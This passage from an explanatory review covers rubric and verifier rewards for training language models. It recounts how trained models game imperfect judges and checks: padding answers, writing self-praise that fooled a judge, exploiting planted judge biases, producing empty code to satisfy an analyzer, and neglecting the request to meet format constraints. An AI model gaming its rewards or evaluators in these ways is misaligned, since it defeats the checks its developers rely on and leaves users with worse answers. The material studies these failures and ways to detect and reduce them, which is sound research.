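With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited GPT-4o-mini's errors about as much as the smaller model did.

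The rate could rise partly because a model runs out of real improvements, which would leave a larger share of errors among the new credits. That less easily explains the HealthBench results. Under GPT-4o-mini, the medical model's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, while the training judge's scores kept rising. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.6%. Both models still ended well above the original.

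Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort, by cause, 53,447 cases in which a model judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a judge might give credit for a recommendation when the criterion also requires the reason behind it. In 35%, the judge inferred something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three causes made up nearly the same shares of each model's errors.

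The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely its members agreed with medical and science experts on a separate set of graded answers, using macro-F1, where 100 is perfect agreement. The panel members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B about 80, and GPT-4o-mini 75 to 76.

### Rubrics that leave things out

To study omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the better judge with the original model's answers. The three panel models first graded both answers by the rubric. Then, without seeing the rubric, they rated them for completeness, factual correctness, concision, relevance, safety and overall quality.

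On 432 of 500 prompts, the graders with the rubric and the judges without it each chose a clear winner by majority vote. The graders preferred the trained model on 86% of these prompts, while the judges preferred the original on 82%. (The paper's main text gives 85.8% and 78.4%.) The table shows the average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. The same models also answered HealthBench questions.

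| Quality | Original, study's prompts | Trained, study's prompts | Original, HealthBench | Trained, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

If these ratings are right, training on the rubric damaged correctness, concision and relevance. The damage was smaller on HealthBench, where the judges without the rubric preferred the original on only 57% of the prompts with a clear result. By these ratings, overall quality also fell less with a better training judge than with GPT-4o-mini, about half as much in medicine and a fifth as much in science. Even so, the science model trained with the better judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with its original.

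The structure of the rubrics suggests a reason. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other unwanted content. Listing facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that reward including something, and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for the others. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

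The model also isn't shown the rubric during training, so mentioning everything is a good way to include the facts the judge will check for. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the criteria in the original medical model's prompt, its answers earned 75% of the available weight by the panel's grading. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini never exceeded 38% without the criteria in its prompt. The original model could already write most of what the rubrics reward, but it needed to be told what each rubric contained.

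Longer answers also contained more false claims. Across checkpoints, answers to the same prompt that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims, but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly changed. This suggests the errors came mainly from saying more. The evidence is correlational, and Mahmoud and colleagues name experiments that would test this explanation, such as changing the weights or adding criteria against specific faults.

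### Are judges without a rubric a fair standard?

The judges in the second comparison had instructions to score five qualities, including concision, and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. An answer that nearly triples in length will almost certainly lose points for concision. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors instead of measuring their share, so a long answer scores lower than a short one with the same error rate.

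*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that model judges tend to favour verbosity, flattery and certain surface forms. In the comparison by Mahmoud and colleagues, all three judges separately preferred the original model to the trained one, on 68% to 73% of prompts. A preference for long answers would have helped the trained model, but the instructions may have removed that bias or pushed the judges too far the other way. The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, which should cancel any preference for the answer that comes first. Their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias, which even models from different companies can have.

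The overall rating also depends on how much a reader values completeness. A doctor checking that nothing has been missed might prefer the longer answer, while a worried parent might prefer the short one. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against human experts on individual criteria but not on overall preferences, so their results don't show which verdict patients or physicians would share. The falls in correctness and relevance are more troubling than the fall in concision, because few readers would want false or irrelevant claims. Experts could check whether those falls are real by reading both answers without knowing which model wrote them.

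### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, researchers can't easily tell which of a judge's many preferences a model has learned to exploit. Wang and colleagues therefore built a testbed, CHERRL, in which they choose the bias themselves:

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

Wang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench. The model received a bonus of 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature in its answer and 0 if it didn't. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself and a fixed format. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and prompt set.

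Models also praise their own answers when nobody has deliberately set up a reward for it. *AdvancedIF* (He et al., 2025), a project on instruction following, reports that models wrote long, favourable evaluations of their own answers, which fooled the judge. The researchers then added criteria that penalize such tricks.

The models in CHERRL found some biases much sooner than others. Wang and colleagues compared how often each feature appeared in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps, using an odds ratio that is above 1 if the feature is more common in good answers.

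| Prompts | Feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The covariance formula for training near the starting model helps explain this order. If a share m of the answers has the feature, its initial growth rate is

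covariance of the feature with the ordinary score + 0.5 × m × (1 − m)

Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the first term was negative and offset part of the bonus. The second term is about 0.005 if 1% of answers have the feature and 0.08 if 20% do. Exploitation would therefore start slowly and then surge, as Wang and colleagues saw in five of the six runs. The small second term for rare features may also explain why the other two combinations showed no exploitation, since the features were rare in those kinds of answer.

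Exploiting a bias could erase most of the benefit of training or leave the model worse than before. The original model scored 42.8 on HealthBench, and ordinary rubric training raised this to 47.4. Training with a bonus for particular words raised it only to 44.4, and a bonus for blessings only to 43.2. With a bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. On an instruction-following test, all three successful biases left the model below its original score.

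Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the start of such behaviour. It had the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the share of each score that came from the bonus. In five of the six runs its estimate was within 16 steps of the reference point, and in the sixth it was 82 steps late. Planted biases are probably easier to find than real ones, since each run had only one and the judge rewarded it consistently.

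### Scores that rise while quality falls

Researchers knew this pattern before rubric rewards became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) optimized a model's outputs against learned reward models and tracked a separate "gold" reward that stood for true quality. The gold reward rose, peaked and then fell as optimization against the learned reward continued.

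Yang and colleagues found the same curve with rubrics. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they graded answers to separate test questions twice, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. In medicine, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet had fallen more than 21 points from its peak by step 600.

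A stronger judge that was always too strict by the same amount would lower the whole curve but couldn't make it turn downwards. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors might change as the model's answers change. The answers also got visibly worse, with repeated headers and lists of placeholders, and late in the science run every answer reached the length limit.

Their remedy, rubric dropout, removes a random set of criteria from the reward at every step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so comparisons between them stay fair. If a model opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy "well organized", it earns nothing for the summary when that criterion is removed. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

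| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline. A developer who stopped ordinary science training at its peak would have had a model about 10 points better than the average late result with dropout. But to find that peak, she needs a second judge or another warning sign. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no judge. They took the answers the model writes with the rubric in its prompt and measured how likely it is to write them without the rubric. In all four main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

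Many rubrics repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens random dropout. If two criteria reward the same behaviour and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Removing similar criteria together raises this to 50% and improved the late scores by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the model was gaming those criteria.

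Almost every result comes from a single training run, so the small differences in medicine could be due to chance. Dropout also can't restore a quality that the rubric never listed, and the evaluation wouldn't show that the quality was missing, because the stronger judge also graded by rubric.

### When a cheap judge is enough

Other evidence suggests that training can work even when a judge makes many mistakes. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested 52 models as rubric graders and chose 12 to supply rewards for training in medicine, law and finance. Three expensive models then scored the results. The table shows some of the judges, with the final scores of two trained models on hard HealthBench questions.

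| Training judge | Agreement with expensive judges | 8-billion model | 1.7-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.03 |

A judge that disagreed with the expensive models on about a fifth of the criteria could train a model as well as a more accurate judge. Across the three subjects, Gemma 4 26B cut the estimated cost of grading by 98.8% compared with the expensive models, and the models trained with it scored on average about 1 point below the best alternative. But the paper's title overstates the result. LFM2 24B's errors as a judge led the smallest model to write answers of about one token, and training with Qwen3 8B as the judge failed for reasons that Plesner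 and colleagues couldn't identify. They also didn't train with the most expensive judges, so they don't know how much better those might have been.

Many of a judge's errors do little harm because training depends only on how answers to the same prompt compare. If a judge is equally lenient towards all of them, the leniency cancels out. Random errors also partly cancel, since each answer's score combines many criteria. The harmful errors are those a model can cause by writing in a certain way, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with GPT-4o-mini.

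A cheap judge need not be inaccurate. GPT-OSS-120B, the more accurate judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, was also one of the 12 candidates Plesner and colleagues considered, and in Plesner and colleagues' initial test it cost about an eighteenth as much as Claude Opus 4.6. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model ended above its original HealthBench score even when trained with the less accurate GPT-4o-mini, so both studies are evidence that training with an imperfect judge can help.

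Plesner and colleagues changed the judge and scored every trained model on listed criteria. These scores would not have shown whether all the models had become equally long-winded or irrelevant in ways the rubrics ignored. There was at least one sign of this in law and finance, where the average answer grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000, and between 35% and 96% of answers were cut off by the end of training. Plesner and colleagues say they can't tell useful detail from padding in these results, and they ran no dedicated test for reward hacking.

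The two answers about nursemaid's elbow show how a judge's errors can matter less than a missing criterion. Suppose a judge gets each criterion wrong at random 20% of the time. It credits a criterion that deserves credit 80% of the time and one that doesn't 20% of the time, so on average

noisy score = 0.2 + 0.6 × correct score

| Rubric | Judge | Short answer | Long answer with the false claim |
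|---|---|---|---|
| Six criteria | Perfect | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Six criteria | 20% random errors | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| With a criterion for false statements | Perfect | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| With a criterion for false statements | 20% random errors | 0.67 | 0.58 |

With only the six original criteria, even a perfect judge scores the answer with the false claim higher, but adding the new criterion makes even the careless judge score the accurate answer higher on average. This advantage disappears if the careless judge's errors aren't random. A judge that usually misses false statements in confident, well-formatted answers would credit the long answer with avoiding them, raising that answer's score to 17/19, or 0.89.

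## How should checks and judged scores be combined in one reward?

Many developers use both checks and model judges in one reward because checks miss qualities that readers care about, and judges sometimes credit answers with qualities they lack. A check can block reward for wrong answers that the judge scores highly, and the judge's score can separate good correct answers from poor ones. Whether this works depends on the formula that combines the two scores.

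### Adding the scores or gating them

Suppose a model writes four versions of the function that imports customer records. A program runs the tests, and a judge rates the design from 0 to 1. Version A passes the tests, but its code is tangled and the judge gives it 0.2. Version B passes and is clear, so it gets 0.8. Version C is the clearest and gets 0.9, but it fails a test. Version D is messy and gets 0.3, and it also fails.

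The simplest blended reward adds a weighted judge's score to the result of the check. Meta's researchers used a reward of this kind for factual answers, with extra terms for detail and relevance. A gate counts the judge's score only if the answer passes the check. The table shows the advantage version A would receive under several rules.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Advantage of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
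| Check alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Check + 2 × judge | 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 | −0.28 |
| Check + 0.5 × judge | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.15 | +0.65 |
| Gate: check × judge | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | −0.15 |
| Gated bonus: check × (1 + 0.5 × judge) | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 |

With a weight of 2, version C earns more than version A, so training favours a broken function over a working one. With a weight of 0.5, both working functions beat both broken ones. To find the general condition, suppose the judge's scores run from a lowest value L to a highest value H, and the weight is w. The worst passing answer earns 1 + wL and the best failing answer earns wH. Every passing answer therefore beats every failing one if

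w × (H − L) < 1

For scores between 0 and 1, any weight below 1 is safe. In this group, A and C differ by only 0.7, so any weight below about 1.43 would keep the order. If passing were worth 10, as in *Tulu 3*, both limits would be ten times as high. Many learned reward models produce scores with no fixed range, so no weight is safe until the developer clips or rescales the scores.

Multiplying the two scores also ranks broken functions last, but version B scores so much higher than the rest that version A falls below the group's average, so training discourages version A even though it works. The gated bonus avoids this here by rewarding the pass separately. But when most of a group passes, the worst of the passing answers may still fall below the average, even with the bonus.

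### A safe margin for coding agents

Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, chose their weights to satisfy this condition. They trained an agent with 30 billion parameters to repair bugs in real projects and to write a test for each repair. Its reward was

reward = 3.0 × correctness + 1.0 × test score + 0.4 × edit score + 0.2 × process score

Correctness is 1 if the patch passes the project's own tests, which the agent never sees, and 0 otherwise. The test score runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and depends mainly on how many deliberately broken patches the agent's test catches. The other two scores run from 0 to 1. One rewards editing a plausible place in the code, and the other rewards reproducing the bug before changing anything. Both count only if the patch is correct or the test score is positive.

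The extra terms can differ by at most 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.6, which is less than the 3.0 for correctness. A correct patch earns at least 2.5 and an incorrect one at most 2.1. None of the extra terms is a judged quality score, but the arithmetic would be the same if one were.

The researchers varied the reward and tested the agents on 270 bugs held out of training. Precision in the table is the share of correct patches among those the agent's own tests accept. The full reward gives extra credit to the individual lines of a test that catch broken patches.

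| Reward | Bugs fixed at the first attempt | Precision of the agent's tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correctness only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Full reward | 43.0% | 41.7% |
| Full reward, less weight on correctness | 38.9% | 43.2% |
| Full reward, edit and process scores ungated | 41.1% | 37.9% |

The agent fixed more bugs with the extra reward terms than with a reward for correctness alone. Reducing the weight on correctness produced slightly better tests but about 11 fewer bug fixes. Removing the gate reduced fixes by 1.9 points, or about five bugs, which on its own is weak evidence that the gate helps.

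The bugs were new to the agent, but the training reward used the same kind of project tests that measured success. Mohsin and colleagues had also studied all 270 bugs while developing the method. They didn't rate the design of the patches, so the experiment supports the weighting as a way to get correct code but doesn't show whether the code is easy to maintain.

### When every answer fails

On a hard task, all four versions of the import function may fail. A gate gives each of them zero, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, just as with the check alone. Adding the judge's score to the check instead still gives the answers different rewards, which can help or do harm depending on what the score measures.

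Suppose the added score comes from a code analyzer and has a weight of 0.5. Three serious but failed attempts at the function score 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and an empty function scores 1 because it triggers no warnings. The rewards are 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.5, so the empty function gets an advantage of about +1.65 and the other three get negative advantages. The weight is low enough that any working function would get a higher reward than an empty one, but this group has no working function.

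Kadam's review found this failure in some models trained on a single automatic measure of code quality, which learned to write trivial code. The review also found that methods that revise code in response to analyzer warnings kept it correct mainly when they required each revision to pass a test or meet a similar condition. A reward for quality alone is also a partial check, because it doesn't measure whether the program works.

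A score that reflects how close an answer is to being right can make failing answers useful. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combined an answer-checking program with a reward model trained to grade mathematics. They report that simply blending the two made training unstable. Their method instead sorts the answers to each problem into those that pass and those that fail, then rescales the reward model's scores within each set. If s is an answer's position in its set, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, then

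reward of a failing answer = −α + 2α × s

reward of a passing answer = (1 − β) + 2β × s

With α and β both at 0.1, the four versions of the import function would earn 0.9, 1.1, 0.1 and −0.1. Passing answers stay above failing ones as long as α + β is less than 1. The rescaling discards the size of the differences between the reward model's scores, so two passing answers with scores of 0.80 and 0.81 would also earn 0.9 and 1.1.

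The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, then used different rewards to train copies of it on 2,000 problems. Some copies trained on problems whose answers a program can easily compare, and others on problems whose answers can take many forms. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of tests.

| Reward | Trained on easy-to-check problems: easy tests | Hard tests | Trained on hard-to-check problems: easy tests | Hard tests |
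|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after fine-tuning) | 48.2% | 47.1% | 48.2% | 47.1% |
| Check alone | 58.3% | 57.1% | 47.4% | 54.2% |
| Reward model alone | 56.4% | 54.6% | 55.1% | 53.7% |
| Both, rescaled | 62.0% | 66.3% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

The combination did best in every column, and it had the best averages with a weaker starting model too. Differences among failing answers contributed more than differences among passing ones, which may be partly because many failing answers were right. On 750 answers to hard-to-check problems, the best program that Tao and colleagues tried accepted 68.4% of the correct ones, and another accepted only 38.6%. The reward model at its most lenient setting accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones. With the rescaled reward, the reward model could rank the answers that the program had rejected but could not move them above any that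 the program had accepted.

For the hard tests, a separate language model graded the answers against reference solutions, so those results don't depend on the program used in training. But both sets of tests measure only whether the answer is right. The experiment shows that a judge can compensate for an inaccurate check, not that it improves qualities the check doesn't cover.

### Obeying the format and ignoring the question

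Format instructions are a better test of coverage, because a program can check the format but not whether the answer is good. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models to obey constraints such as a maximum number of sentences. They also built IFBench, a benchmark of 58 kinds of constraint that are not in the training data.

After training, a model with 8 billion parameters improved from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a model judge compares answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues found that the trained models tended to put the constraint ahead of the task. For example, if someone asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, a model can satisfy the constraint most easily by writing very little of the recipe. The researchers suggested adding a preference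 reward to restore the balance.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, measured the loss more directly. They gave five versions of small open models the same kind of training and had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how well each answer addressed the underlying request. On average, the share of IFBench prompts on which the models met every constraint rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the rating fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

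The rating fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model met the constraints both before and after training. Some loss is unavoidable when a constraint makes a good answer harder to write, and an untrained model may get a better rating by ignoring the constraint, but the drop on these prompts shows that this can't explain the whole decline. The reward didn't include the rating, so the drop is held-out evidence that training on the check lowered quality.

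Yoon and colleagues then tested a judge's bonus, adapting a rule from the IFBench researchers:

reward = share of constraints met + 0.1 if at least one constraint is met and the judge's score is above a threshold

The threshold was the judge's average score on the training prompts. A training prompt had at most five constraints, so meeting one more was worth at least 0.2, and the bonus could never make up for missing one. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the method raised the quality ratings well above those from training on constraints alone. But the judge and the final rater, though different models, were given the same instructions, so the final rating was only partly held out for these runs.

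### Using likelihood instead of a judge

Yoon and colleagues also developed a bonus that needs no judge. It assumes that a good answer to "explain photosynthesis using exactly five numbers" should still be a plausible answer to "explain photosynthesis". A bare list of five numbers meets the constraint but would be a very unlikely reply to the request without it.

Before training, the starting model writes one answer with the constraint and another without it. A program then calculates the average log-probability per token that the starting model assigns to each answer when given only the request. These two values usually form the lower and upper ends of a band. During training, an answer below the band earns only its constraint score. An answer within the band earns an extra 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint, and an answer above the band earns nothing.

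The upper limit penalizes answers for being too plausible. The researchers added it because rewarding likelihood without a limit taught the model to repeat phrases, which are easy to predict. The table shows the results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Training | All constraints met | Quality rating (1 to 10) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
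| Constraints and unlimited likelihood bonus | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Constraints and likelihood band | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

The band preserved quality but gave up about two thirds of the improvement on constraints. A much stronger KL penalty also preserved quality, but it raised the share of prompts with all constraints met to only 23.0%. The band therefore achieved more than keeping the model close to where it started.

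AdvancedIF is a fairer comparison of the judge's bonus and the band, because neither reward used its rubrics. The table shows the share of AdvancedIF's criteria that two of the models met.

| Training | Tülu 3, 8 billion parameters | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 77.8% |
| Constraints only | 65.6% | 78.0% |
| Constraints and judge's bonus | 70.5% | 81.5% |
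| Constraints and likelihood band | 73.3% | 80.9% |

Each bonus did better than the constraints alone on both models, and neither bonus was clearly better than the other. The band adds less overhead because it reuses a copy of the starting model that training already keeps for the KL penalty. However, it assumes that the starting model already answers the request well. If the starting model explains photosynthesis badly, that bad explanation defines the band.

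### Averages and all-or-nothing rules

Some developers use no gate at all. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine three scores, each between 0 and 1. Before training, language models write a rubric for each prompt and small programs for any requirements that code can check, such as a word limit. During training, a judge grades the answer against the rubric and separately rates it as a whole:

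reward = (rubric score + share of checks passed + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

If α is 1 and the judge's two scores agree, this equals (check + 2 × judge's score) / 3. The four versions of the import function would earn 0.47, 0.87, 0.60 and 0.20, so the broken version C would again score higher than the working version A. That is a mistake for an import function, but a reader may want an essay's quality to outweigh a 200-word limit, because a good essay of 210 words can be more useful than a bad one of 190.

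To measure what the checks add, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without them, keeping everything else the same.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 13.4 | 50.4 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 19.3 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and checks | 69.2 | 21.3 | 59.3 |

The checks helped most on IFEval and IFBench, where programs also check the answers. The small gain on WritingBench suggests that rewarding the checks didn't make the writing worse. The rubric and overall score may have prevented the neglect that Pyatkin and colleagues saw. Weng and colleagues did not compare their average with a gate, and they acknowledge that the average has no special handling for scores that strongly disagree.

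At the other extreme, a reward can be the lowest score on any criterion, so that one failure reduces it to zero. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this rule. Applied to a biography with 30 factual claims, the rule would give almost every early attempt zero, and checking every claim would take a lot of work. *RLAC* therefore trains a second model, the critic, to pick out a claim that is likely to be false, and an external checker tests only that claim. The writer gets the reward if the claim passes, and otherwise the critic does.

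In eight-sentence biographies written by a model with 8 billion parameters, this training reduced false claims from 12.0 to 3.0 per biography and raised true claims from 22.5 to 24.3. It used 76,800 calls to the checker, compared with 438,949 for a method that checks every claim. The same fact checker supplied both the reward and these counts, so the counts aren't held-out measures. They also don't show whether the biographies included the most important facts. Wu and colleagues argue that the best way to combine criteria depends on the prompt. For instance, a single false claim is much more likely than a clumsy sentence to ruin a medical answer.

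### When every answer passes

As a model improves, more of its groups contain only passing answers. In those groups, the check adds the same amount to every reward, so only the judge's score can give one answer a higher reward than another. If each answer to a problem passes with probability p, a group of eight contains only passing answers with probability p⁸. That is 0.4% when p is 50%, 43% when p is 90% and 92% when p is 99%.

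A small weight on the judge does not prevent this. Suppose all four versions of the import function pass, with the same judge scores as before. Their advantages are −1.15, +0.82, +1.15 and −0.82 whether the weight is 0.5 or 0.001, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The weight matters only in groups where some answers pass and others fail. A developer who sets it low to guard against an unreliable judge may still end up training almost entirely on that judge's preferences.

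Weng and colleagues leave out the division by the standard deviation, so halving the judge's weight halves the advantages in a group where every answer passes the checks. The threshold that Yoon and colleagues tested also limits the judge's influence. Once every answer in a group meets the constraints and clears the threshold, all of them earn the same reward, and a higher score from the judge doesn't increase it.

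Developers can also limit when they use the judge. DeepSeek, for example, added its learned helpfulness reward only near the end of DeepSeek-R1's training. It computed the reward for keeping to one language with a program that counts words, which gave the model less room to exploit that reward.

Weng and colleagues do the reverse, starting with more weight on the judge's overall score and reducing it steadily during training. They reason that a general impression is most useful while answers are still poor and that specific criteria matter more later. Both schedules limit how much the model trains on a broad judgment of quality. DeepSeek applies that judgment to a model that already reasons well, while Weng and colleagues withdraw it as answers improve and more of them pass. Weng and colleagues did not test other schedules, so we can't tell from their results whether a judge helps more early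 or late.

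## What helps when some qualities cannot be scored?

Nobody can write a reliable score for some qualities, such as whether a function was worth writing. A developer can still try to protect these qualities by training less hard on the check, changing the check as the model changes, giving the unscored decisions to someone else, or measuring quality without rewarding it.

### Stopping early and staying close

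Stopping training early and penalizing drift from the starting model both limit how far a check can change a model, and both give up some improvement on the check. In the earlier example where passing answers were more often badly designed, stopping at λ = ln 4 left 44% of answers well designed, compared with 40% after full training. But only 32% of answers at the early stop were both correct and well designed, compared with 40% after full training, so the early stop preserved more good design only by keeping some well-designed functions that don't work.

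Limiting optimization is more useful when the highest scores go to bad answers, as they did with the fast, unreadable functions. In Pham and colleagues' citation experiment, a KL penalty reduced the damage but also eliminated more than half of the gain in reward. In Yoon and colleagues' experiment, a KL penalty preserved answer quality but eliminated nearly all of the improvement on constraints.

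### Choosing at random from the best fraction

Another way to limit optimization is to use a quantilizer, which ranks options by their score and picks one at random from the best fraction. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses from the top 10% of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would likely take or the answers a model gives before training.

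The table applies quantilizers to the earlier example in which a function earns 1 point for passing the tests and 2 for passing them at top speed.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average score | Well-designed functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (starting model) | 0.51 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 54% |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 0% |

Keeping half the answers removes the failures and leaves few of the fast, unreadable functions, but it gives up almost half of the highest possible score. A KL penalty tuned to the same average score of 1.02 would produce fewer well-designed functions (51%). It would still allow some failures, offset in the average by more of the fast functions.

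A quantilizer makes each option at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so its average harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, provided that harm can't be negative. Such a limit could matter because, as Cross and colleagues prove, a proxy can match people's values closely in nearly every state of the world and still give its highest score to the worst one. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches. It agrees with people about three of the four settings but prefers the fourth, which makes two trains collide. A full optimizer would always choose the collision. If human operators caused it once in 10,000 times, a 0.1-quantilizer based on their behaviour would cause it at most once in 1,000.

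The limit weakens greatly over repeated choices. An agent that makes five choices in a row, each from the top 10%, could make a harmful sequence up to 100,000 times as likely as it is under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and depend strongly on the base distribution.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) analyses quantilizers that learn from human demonstrations. Their performance guarantee requires an upper limit on how good the unscored part of a demonstration can be. Without that limit, a few superb demonstrations could offset disastrous ones in the average, and the quantilizer might choose the disastrous ones. Only imitating all the demonstrations would then have a guarantee.

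Carey also tested the method in three simple games by ranking human demonstrations with a flawed reward and training a model to imitate the highest-ranked ones. In one game, a simulated robot had to stay upright and move forward, but the flawed reward measured how far it leaned. An agent that fully optimized this reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers trained with this method performed better on the true objective than full optimizers in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the robot game, and only when trained on the top 1% of demonstrations. In the other two games, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

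The right fraction is hard to choose because it depends on the unscored harm. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open how an agent could adjust its threshold as it gains experience.

### Updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems about losses from an incomplete proxy assume the proxy never changes. In the second half of their paper, a person inspects the world at regular intervals and each time can keep the proxy, replace it or switch off the robot optimizing it.

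Inspections alone don't guarantee a gain. Between inspections, a robot could destroy most of an omitted attribute for a tiny increase in the proxy, so in the worst case the person does best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. The robot must also change the world slowly relative to the time between inspections, and it must not interfere with the person's updates. She must know how sensitive her utility is to each attribute. Roughly speaking, each further gain in an attribute must also add no more utility than the last and take at least as many resources.

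Under these assumptions, she can keep gaining utility by putting the attributes with the highest current sensitivity in the proxy. Suppose the content recommender starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a utility of 16. If the proxy contains revenue and engagement quality, and the system takes all the resources it needs from diversity, utility rises to 19.4. Revenue, engagement quality and diversity are then all about 4.1, and well-being is still 7. Three attributes now have equally high sensitivity, so a proxy with room for only two can no longer guarantee a gain.

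To reach the maximum of 20, the robot must also hold constant every attribute left out of the proxy. The person then puts the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy, and the robot trades one for the other. Here, she could start with diversity and well-being, and three such updates would bring all four attributes to 5. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that holding a large and unknown set of attributes constant is hard in practice.

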